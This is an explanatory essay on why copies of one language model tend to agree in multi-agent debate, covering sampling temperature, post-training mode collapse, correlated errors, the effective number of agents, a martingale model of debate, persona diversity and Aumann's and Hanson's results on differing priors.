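# Making copies of one AI model disagree usefully: how to give identical agents different worldviews in debate

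## Why copies of one AI model tend to agree

Multi-agent debate is a way to get better answers from language models by having several agents work on the same question. An agent is one running instance of a model, with its own prompt, memory and tools. The agents answer separately, read one another's answers, revise over several rounds, and then vote. Usually they are copies, meaning that they run on the same model with the same weights (the billions of numbers set by training). Copies start with the same ability, knowledge and blind spots, so a debate among them often repeats what one copy would have said alone.

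In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then head of Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel suggested that human teams may have more diversity than teams of AIs, and that raising a model's temperature (roughly, its randomness) just gives gibberish. He asked how to get AI agents to differ more in the way that "different scientists have different prejudices or different ideas".

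Sutskever attributed the similarity between models to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, because everyone pre-trains on much the same data. He said some differentiation starts in post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant, because each company makes its own choices there. A little later he suggested having several agents compete on one problem while each sees what the others are trying. An agent that sees an approach is already taken then has a reason to pursue another.

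Later measurements support the part about training fairly well, but it concerns differences between models. Copies of one model also share their post-training, so whatever a company does there to distinguish its model from a rival's doesn't make the copies differ from one another.

### What a copy is, and what can differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a program converts the scores into probabilities and randomly draws a token according to them, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) represents an agent's answer to a question x as a draw from f(x; θ), where θ is the model's weights. Copies have the same θ, so their answers to the same question differ only because of the random draws.

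The random seed starts the random draws. Two copies with the same prompt and different seeds can diverge at any token where more than one continuation is reasonably likely. Temperature controls how often that happens. The program divides each token's score z by the temperature T before computing probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 70%, 22% and 7% at T = 2. At T = 0.5, the most likely token's probability rises to 99%.

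Raising the temperature can also produce gibberish. At any point in an answer, thousands of tokens in the model's vocabulary make no sense, and a higher temperature makes them more likely along with the sensible alternatives. If one draw in a hundred picks a nonsensical token, a 300-token answer has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the model has to continue the answer from it.

Often the temperature can't be changed. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, gave short prompts to 105 models, then repeated the run with a requested temperature of zero. The spread of answers did not change for 47 of them, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, report that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 do not accept a changed temperature in thinking mode.

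Patel was asking for something that different seeds don't provide. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possible answers before it sees the evidence or arguments. Two economists who read the same jobs report and make opposite forecasts probably started from different priors. A worldview is a set of priors and habits of interpretation that shapes an agent's answers across many questions. Changing the seed doesn't change the model's priors or its habits of interpretation. If the model gives answer A a 70% chance, about seven copies in ten will answer A, and the other three will differ only because of random sampling, not because they have information that the seven lack.

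### Debate and voting on one question

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure. One of its examples comes from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Someone writes a positive integer on each face of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The eight corner numbers add up to 1001. Do the six faces add up to (A) 18, (B) 13, (C) 1001 or (D) 31? The answer is D, because the corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, and 7 + 11 + 13 = 31.

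In the first round, three copies of one ChatGPT model independently answered A, C and D, each giving its reasoning. For the second round, the program added the other two agents' responses to each agent's prompt and asked for an updated answer. All three answered D, so the final vote was unanimous.

Majority voting skips the discussion and takes the most common of several independent first-round answers. When all the answers come from one model, it is also called self-consistency. On the cube question, A, C and D get one vote each. Breaking the tie at random picks D one time in three, so debate looks clearly better.

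But the debate generated six answers and the vote only three. Suppose a copy picks D 40% of the time and each of the other three letters 20%. A vote among three such copies picks D about 45% of the time, and a vote among six about 53%, even though no copy has read another's answer. A fair test therefore lets both methods generate the same number of answers. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which credits self-consistency to Wang and colleagues, points out that the early debate papers had no such control. On a hundred grade-school maths problems, Du and colleagues got 77% from a single agent, 81% from a vote and 85% from debate, with a margin of about four points on each figure. They left the vote out for MMLU because, they said, individual responses are hard to compare. That reason makes sense for the biographies they also tested, but it is rather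 odd for MMLU, where each answer is one of four letters.

Later comparisons do give voting and debate the same number of answers. For example, three agents debating over three rounds produce nine answers, so the vote also uses nine. When *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) did this with small models, debate's advantage disappeared, and the difference on two maths tests and MMLU was indistinguishable from zero. Debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents re-read their peers' answers every round.

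*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that voting did at least as well as debate overall, even though it used less computation. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 76.9% over seven tests when they voted on their first answers, against 73.8% for the best form of debate. The whole gap came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%; their averages on the other six tests were about the same. With a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B, voting beat the best form of debate on six of the seven tests.

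Some evidence favors debate over voting. The debate method in *Remember and Reweight* (2026) beat a nine-answer vote on average with all three models tested. But that method also adds a memory of past experience and an estimate of confidence, so the gain may not come from the debate itself. On economics questions where most copies began with a wrong answer, all three debate methods compared in the paper stayed below 10% accuracy. Neither voting nor debate helps much when copies are wrong on the same questions, a tendency known as error correlation.

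So far, the agents have been peers who revise their answers. In AI safety, "debate" can also mean a contest, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, in which agents argue as opponents and a human judge decides who is right. Du and colleagues distinguish this from their own method. Sutskever seems to have had the adversarial kind in mind when he told Patel that self-play, in which agents train by competing with one another, was being used in debate and in set-ups where one model checks another's work for mistakes. The rules of the contest make opponents disagree, and their disagreement is meant to help the judge check a claim. Sameness is a much bigger problem for peers, because they have no assigned sides and nothing to discuss if their first answers agree.

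### How alike the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' responses to the same request are. The study collected 50 responses from each model, at temperature 1, to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. It scored the similarity of any two responses, with 1 as the maximum, using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses was above 0.8. Responses from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Even at temperature 2, with a sampling rule that discards the least likely tokens, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8.

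Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity measure makes this look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues gave only pairs of responses to different prompts as a reference point, and those score around 0.1 because they have nothing in common. Two responses to the same prompt that express different ideas (time as a river, time as a thief) already score about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs pass 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* still pass 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses contained a river. It is harder to say whether that is a fault, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and nobody had collected human answers to the same prompts.

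Parikh's census avoids the embedding problem by counting exact matches among one-word answers. The 105 models produced "oak" 95% of the time when prompted to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when prompted for any word at all. Older records of people's first answers exist for 20 of the categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. For trees, only 31% of people said oak first. The human records come from American undergraduates around 2004, so this isn't a matched experiment, but a wider sample of people would probably give more varied answers.

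In a debate among copies of one model, how consistently the model answers matters more than how much its answers differ from other models'. Claude Fable 5 is mildly eccentric by the census's measure. When asked to name a cheese and a fruit, it chose gouda and mango in all eight runs, while most models gave other answers. A panel of eight copies would therefore all give the same unusual answers.

### How post-training narrows a model

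Post-training typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that score well on a reward, which usually comes from human ratings. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for where this ends up:

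π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before this stage, r is the reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the model favors the better one by about 52 to 48 at β = 1, 73 to 27 at β = 10, and more than 99 to 1 at β = 50. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. Raters don't much care which one a sentence uses, but the optimal model after training picks one of them nearly every time.

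*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators rating responses tend to favour those the base model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Reinforcement learning on final results does not correct this bias. If two right answers earn the same reward, a model that always gives one of them scores as well as a model that alternates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse onto one answer to the objective of maximising expected reward rather than to careless tuning.

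The training stage that reduces variety most seems to depend on the data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with a checkpoint released after every stage. The reasoning version, which learned from the outputs of two teacher models, lost 62% of its variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning. The chat version, trained on broader data, lost 38% in that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both finished with a little over a third of the base model's variety. Vocabulary did not shrink in the same way and sometimes grew, so sixteen responses could be worded differently but amount to fewer than two distinct ones. Part of the loss is welcome, since training also removes wrong answers. On one coding test, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct programs, while on a test of following instructions,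 83% was among correct responses.

Parikh's results fit Sutskever's diagnosis quite well. In three open model families, the base model already ranked the census's most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. The model picks up its favourite answer in pre-training, and supervised fine-tuning makes it give that answer. Post-training can also make models differ. Of two DeepSeek releases built on the same base, one gave eight identical answers in 35 of 96 categories and the other in 7. Collapse isn't inevitable either, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that some models are more varied than the text they should match.

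Telling each copy what to believe may not be enough to make them disagree, because training can weaken a model's ability to follow such instructions. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, then instructed them to answer from the other side. The longer the training ran, the less the instruction worked, mostly because the models could no longer pick out which answer matched the requested view. Further training only on recognising the matching answer restored much of that ability. The original training was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture that goes into a commercial assistant.

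Even if the instruction works, it still has to add information about the right answer that a single copy would not have supplied. A new random seed changes what a copy says but gives it no reason for the change. Asking for originality mostly produces another cliché: when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Rewarding copies for being different, along the lines Sutskever suggested, would still require a source of approaches worth taking. A persona (a written description of a character, profession or outlook) gives a copy something to argue from, but only what its author put in. A designer who hard-codes five agents by writing each one's view in advance has already decided which views the debate will contain.

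## What a group of copies can add beyond one

A group of copies does better than a single copy only if their mistakes differ enough to cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the error correlation, r, which is 0 if the copies make mistakes independently and 1 if they all fail on exactly the same questions.

### The effective number of agents

Give each of n agents a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average score is then the share of the group that is wrong. If every agent's score has variance v, and every pair of scores has correlation r, the average has variance

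(v/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent agents, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally noisy:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between any two copies is r, then n copies are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents, which is called the effective number of agents. With r = 0.5, nine copies count as 9/(1 + 4) = 1.8 independent agents and a hundred count as 1.98. Adding more copies can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for the tendency of people from one household or village to give similar answers.

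Copies' errors are correlated across questions, even though their random draws are independent, because the same questions are hard for every copy. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and each copy is right 90% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the other half, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The error correlation is the variance of those success rates, 0.09, divided by 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.375. At that correlation, nine copies count as 2.25 independent ones.

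A vote among nine copies is less accurate here than a single copy. The vote is right 99.9% of the time on the easy half but only 10% of the time on the hard half, where most copies pick the wrong option, so its overall accuracy is 55%. Nine agents with 60% accuracy and independent errors would reach 73% by voting. Voting removes the noise from random sampling and leaves the model's most common answer to each question, so adding more copies doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

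Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, applied the formula to repeated attempts by single models at 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The estimated correlations were all negative because of how they were calculated, so they aren't evidence for Nitarach's interpretation that random sampling already makes the errors independent. Nitarach estimated r separately for each problem, using the observed share of right answers in place of the true success rate. For N attempts, this always gives −1/(N − 1) when some answers are right and others wrong, which is −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three.

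In the competition, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 problems on average with eight attempts per problem and a vote, and 42 in its best run. If someone could have picked out a right answer whenever one appeared among 20 attempts, the score would have been about 45.5. Copies sometimes produce a right answer that loses the vote. Recovering it requires a way to tell which minority answer is right, such as a program that checks solutions or, if debate works, a good argument.

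### How alike the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the HELM leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on a HuggingFace leaderboard (13% by chance). These figures are separate from r, which measures whether two models fail on the same questions, whatever wrong answers they give. Both affect the result of a vote. If the wrong answers are spread over several options, the right one can win with well under half of the votes.

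More accurate models made more similar errors. On HELM, agreement between two models was about 2 percentage points higher if they shared a developer, and more than 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure, CAPA, is

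(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy on four-option questions, it is 81.3%. If those models actually agreed 90% of the time, their CAPA would be 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that more capable models had higher CAPA.

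The same paper has some evidence that differences between models can be useful. Across 12 pairs, a stronger model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two made different mistakes, even after correcting for the gap in their accuracy. But these pairs were different models rather than copies of one model, and the weaker model had first been trained on the task.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, r, the average correlation between the models' errors, was 0.39. This made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the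 time and its best member 71.8%. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of judges to 1.9.

People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

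Copies of one model should be more alike than models from seven families. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per question from the same weights and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to a question are the same. For example, if five of the eight are wrong, four of them B and one C, the chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 60%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the average was about 60% for two Qwen3 models that answered directly and 75% to 77% when they reasoned first. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which uses the same exam, wrong answers from different models were the same 42% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and questions aren't matched, but the gap is large.

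Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. It also made the models right more often, so voting didn't get worse overall. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

With stronger models, repeated answers can differ too little for a vote to help much. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), four leading models of 2025 each answered a 77-question law-school admission test five times. For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the vote got the same score as the first attempt, and for Claude Opus 4 it gained two questions. On a set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no right answer wrong. When a model missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong answer all five times.

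More complex ways of counting the votes help little. Althoubi tried seven methods that give confident answers more weight. Across eight models and five tests, none reliably beat a simple majority vote. Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard method for estimating each judge's error rates. Neither approach closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel of independent judges.

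### The price of being different

Making agents less alike can backfire if it also makes them less accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each accepts it. If both are 10% and r = 0.36, the two models make the same mistake on 4.2% of false claims. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%. But if whatever lowered r also raised each model's error rate to 15%, the shared mistakes would rise to 5.6%.

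They measured those two values of r, the higher one for pairs of models from the same family and the lower one for pairs from different families. They read each model's verdicts from its internal activations with two kinds of classifier. Choosing a partner from another family reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind, but increased them from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Replacing a model with one from another family is a much bigger change than giving a copy a new prompt, so it would be surprising if a new prompt reduced shared mistakes much more.

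Agreement among similar agents is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, against about 0.02% for independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues suggest detecting shared mistakes without an answer key by asking two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share a mistake. But the check misses the error when both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and copies are prone to that kind of consistent error.

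### Debate as counting

In Choi and colleagues' mathematical model of debate, agents can change one another's minds, but on average debate doesn't change their beliefs. This influence may therefore not make debate better than a vote.

Each agent has a weight for every possible answer. With two options, an agent at (3, 2) puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. To answer, it draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Weights of (3, 2) give pairs that average 60% and 40% but vary a good deal, while (30, 20) gives the same average with much less variation. The agent's belief in the right answer is its overall probability of giving that answer, here 3/(3 + 2), or 60%.

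In every round, each agent reads all the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an option's weight for each agent that chose it. Suppose five agents start at (3, 2). If four of them answer correctly, all five move to (7, 3) and their belief rises to 70%. If only one does, they move to (4, 6) and it falls to 40%. The full set of possibilities is:

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New weights | New belief in the right answer |
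|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 50% |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 80% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is 60%, exactly where the agents began.

The general proof is short. Let an agent's weights add up to A and its belief in the right answer be p, so that the weight on the right answer is pA. If N agents answer and each is right with probability p, the expected number of right answers is pN. The expected new belief is therefore

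(pA + pN) / (A + N) = p

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. Its expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A single debate may move the belief towards the truth or away from it, but on average debate doesn't bring it any closer.

The majority vote is slightly less accurate after the round. Before it, three or more of the five agents are right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, all five share one of the beliefs in the table, and if they answer again, the majority is right 66.7% of the time on average. The agents' average accuracy is unchanged, but they tend to be right or wrong together.

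In the model, each agent treats the five answers as five new pieces of evidence, even though all five are drawn from the same starting belief that it holds itself. The answers contain no information about the question that the agent didn't already have, so an agent that took into account that its peers were copies wouldn't change its belief at all.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if the right answer is the single most likely one. The guarantee is weak for small groups. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong ones have 20% each, it applies only to groups of more than 100. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, a larger group is more likely to choose it.

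### What the experiments found

The seven tests covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and choosing the more helpful or harmless of two chatbot responses. Longer debates fell further behind voting than two-round ones, as these averages for five agents show:

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
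|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

With three GPT-4 agents on four of the tests, voting and debate finished within two points of each other.

Choi and colleagues then tracked the average accuracy of the individual agents over five rounds, which should stay level if the martingale is a good description. Qwen's accuracy stayed level on the medical questions and one of the common-sense tests, but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The record also seems to begin after the first exchange, since Qwen agents answering alone were right 81% of the time on arithmetic, but the record for arithmetic starts at 54%. If so, the largest change was a drop that happened before the record begins. In those cases wrong answers seem to have influenced the agents more than right ones, which can't happen in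 the martingale model.

The real agents read one another's full responses, so they had arguments to weigh. Their accuracy rarely rose much, so these small models probably gained little from those arguments.

### Counting answers and weighing arguments

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them. Suppose instead that right answers tend to come with better arguments, so agents add 2 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. Five agents at (3, 2) would then have an expected belief of 68% after one round instead of 60%. If the wrong answers came with the more persuasive arguments, the belief would fall. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether debate helps agents that can follow one another's reasoning, and it takes experiments to find out how well language models do that.

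Choi and colleagues tested how much debate improves when agents are steered toward the right answer. In one version, an agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, well above the 77% from voting. No real system could use this rule, because it requires knowing the answer. They also tried two rules that can be used without knowing the answer. In one, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they switched to the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised debate's accuracy to between 74% and 76%, slightly below voting.

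The proof also assumes that all the agents start with the same belief and see every answer. If each agent sees only some of the others' answers, an individual agent's expected belief can change. For agents that start with different beliefs, Choi and colleagues show that the group's average belief stays the same, as long as every agent sees every answer and each agent's weights add up to the same total.

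For example, let three agents start at (3, 2) and two at (1, 4). Their beliefs in the right answer are 60% and 20%, and the group's average is 44%. The expected number of right answers is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 = 2.2. After one round, the first three have an expected belief of (3 + 2.2)/10 = 52% and the other two have (1 + 2.2)/10 = 32%, so the average is still 44%.

Giving copies different priors therefore doesn't improve the average belief of a group whose agents only count each other's answers. The agents grow more alike as they debate, but if the new priors were worse on average than the old one, the group stays worse. A vote on their first answers can still be more accurate if their errors are less correlated. Debate itself can help only if the different priors lead agents to give reasons that the others can assess.

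Choi and colleagues tried making the agents differ by assigning them professions such as doctor and mathematician. On the medical questions, accuracy rose from 79% to 82% with voting and from 82% to 84% with the best form of debate. On school maths, voting accuracy stayed at 94%. The medical test has 272 questions, so voting gained only eight more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

### Usable evidence and effective channels

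Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measure what a group adds in terms of information. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z everything the agents write. Usable evidence is the amount by which Z reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely options have 2 bits of uncertainty, and a transcript that rules out two of them provides 1 bit of information. The outputs together can't provide more information than the initial uncertainty, and each new output adds only what the earlier ones lacked.

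For copies there is a tighter limit, which Yang and colleagues do not draw out. If copies have only the question, the same weights θ and different random seeds, then however many there are,

I(Z; Y | X) ≤ I(θ; Y | X)

The seeds are independent of the right answer, so any information about it in the outputs must come from the weights. More copies can still be useful, because one may produce something the model learned but rarely outputs, as with the maths problems solved only once in 20 attempts. Adding information that the weights don't contain requires a different model, a tool or separate evidence.

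Yang and colleagues call each non-redundant source of evidence an effective channel. Two agents count as two channels if they reason along different lines, but as only one if they reason almost identically. In their model, the right answer depends on several independent pieces of evidence, and every channel has the same probability a of revealing each piece. After K channels, on average, at most (1 − a)ᴷ of the original uncertainty remains. If a is 30%, that limit is 70% for one channel, 49% for two and 17% for five. This would explain why the first few agents help most.

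Counting the true channels would require the right answers, so Yang and colleagues use a substitute, K\*, which needs only the agents' outputs. A program turns each output into an embedding and scales it to length 1. It puts the similarities between all pairs of outputs into an n × n matrix, divides the matrix by n and finds its eigenvalues λ. These add up to 1 and describe how the outputs spread over independent directions in the embedding space. Then

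K\* = 2 to the power of −Σ λ log₂ λ

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical outputs give K\* = 1, unrelated ones give 2, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1.22.

### Two diverse agents against sixteen alike

The experiments used three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on seven tests. The baseline was 16 agents with the same model and the same prompt, averaged over the three models. The best-known result is that two diverse agents can match those 16. The number needed depends heavily on how the agents differ:

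| How the agents differ | Agents needed in a vote | Agents needed in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 8 | 12 |
| Model only | 4 | 4 |
| Model and persona | 2 | 2 |

The two agents that matched 16 ran on different models, so they weren't copies. For copies with different personas, both the saving in agents and the gain in accuracy were much smaller. The best persona group averaged 66.0% in a vote, against 65.5% for the best group without personas. Some individual effects were larger. On formal logic, personas raised the voting accuracy of 16 Llama copies from 43% to 55%, while that of 16 Mistral copies fell by a point.

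A further problem with the two-agent vote, which scored 67.7% against 65.3% for the 16, is that neither agent can outvote the other. If a coin flip decides ties, a pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average, so the gain would have to come from better individual agents rather than from the vote. The two-agent debate, which scored 67.9%, is better evidence because its agents could at least learn from each other.

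An extra test with gpt-5-mini is harder to believe. Varied prompts raised the model's accuracy on formal logic from 0–6% to 35–55%. Guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the baseline probably had another problem, such as the format of the answers.

K\* is a poor guide to which differences are useful. On ARC, a set of school science questions, personas raised K\* from 1.20 to 1.35 in the voting groups, but accuracy rose only slightly, from 81.3% to 81.5%. Mixing models raised K\* less, to 1.25, but raised accuracy to 83.8%. A persona changes how an agent writes, which changes the embedding even if the agent has found nothing new. Across all settings, K\*'s correlation with accuracy was about 0.4, or 0.23 with another embedding model.

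The variety among correct agents' outputs predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.54, but measuring it requires knowing the right answers. Part of the correlation may also be automatic, because a group with more correct agents has more correct outputs that can differ.

The theory's assumptions favour diversity. In the model, a channel either reveals a piece of evidence or reveals nothing, so no agent ever argues well for a wrong answer. For voting, Yang and colleagues also assume that agents' outputs are independent once the question and its right answer are fixed. Copies break this assumption when they repeat the same mistake, as Althoubi's did about three times in four on multiple-choice questions after reasoning. The model also gives every channel the same chance of revealing each piece of evidence, so a source that knows nothing relevant counts as much as an expert. Yang and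 colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised and that K\* measures differences in meaning, which may be irrelevant to the task.

### What an intervention has to change

One option is to vary the copies' starting answers, for instance by giving the copies different prompts or by generating many answers and choosing a varied set to open the debate. This can make a vote more accurate if the copies' errors become less correlated and the individual answers don't become too much less accurate. Because the copies share one set of weights, varying their answers can at most bring out more of the knowledge already in those weights.

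Giving the agents different evidence can take the group further. If one agent has read a document that the others haven't, it may be able to settle a question that no number of copies could answer from memory. But the others have to recognise that its answer deserves more weight than one vote, or they will outvote it.

What a group of copies can add beyond one depends on how the agents update their beliefs. If they check one another's arguments or give more weight to confident peers, instead of counting answers, their expected belief in the right answer can rise even without new evidence. This can happen only if right answers come with better arguments or more confidence than wrong ones.

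## Whether a randomly assigned prior is worth defending

Suppose a program tosses a coin to give two copies of one model different priors. One copy starts out 80% confident that a drug works and the other 30%. They read the same trial reports, reason equally well and know about the coin. It is hard to see why either should keep its prior, since each would have the other's if the coin had landed the other way. Economists asked a version of this question about people long before it came up for language models.

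### Why reasoners with the same prior should agree

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. A posterior is the probability a person assigns to the event after seeing their evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

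Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally likely, so after h heads in n tosses their probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each then tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and moves to 2/3, and the other gets tails and moves to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know there was one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

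Agreement may take longer if neither knows how many tosses the other had. The listener can't tell whether an answer of 2/3 came from one head or from three heads and a tail. If it came from four tosses, and the listener saw a single tail, the pooled answer is 4/7, or 57%. Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, their numbers will eventually match.

Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely possibilities, and the event happens in possibilities 1 and 4. Ana can tell only whether the truth is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4, and Ben can tell only whether it is 4. If the truth is 1, Ana's probability is 1/2, Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben can't rule out possibility 3, in which Ana wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Announcing their probabilities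 resolves the disagreement. Ben's announcement of 1/3 rules out possibility 4, so Ana would drop to 0 if the truth were 3. When she stays at 1/2, Ben learns that the truth is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Copies that differ only in their random seeds share a prior and have no private evidence, so ideal reasoners in their position would have no reason to disagree. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues' martingale result.

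Aumann's theorem depends on a common prior, so it no longer applies once the copies are given different priors. Aumann remarks that reconciling probabilities makes sense as a way to exchange information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate". He also mentions John Harsanyi's view that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. People who respect each other still disagree, and Aumann suggests this may be because they suspect each other of systematic biases. Copies of one model have little reason to suspect each other of biases they don't share, apart from the assigned priors.

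### Where the prior came from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that people can't rationally keep different priors if they agree about how they got them. In standard models, a prior is where reasoning starts, so nobody can use probabilities to think about where it came from. Hanson adds an earlier stage, with an imagined "pre-agent" that doesn't yet know which prior each person will receive. The pre-agent's beliefs are the pre-prior, q. Hanson then requires a person's prior to equal the pre-prior updated on the news of who received which prior, a condition called pre-rationality. For an event E, and two priors P and P′, it gives

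q(E | you get P, the other person gets P′) = P(E)

q(E | you get P′, the other person gets P) = P′(E)

If swapping the priors has no bearing on E, the left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) must equal P′(E). In the drug example, the coin toss has no effect on whether the drug works, so the probability that it works should be the same after heads as after tails. A copy that adopts 80% after one result and 30% after the other breaks the condition.

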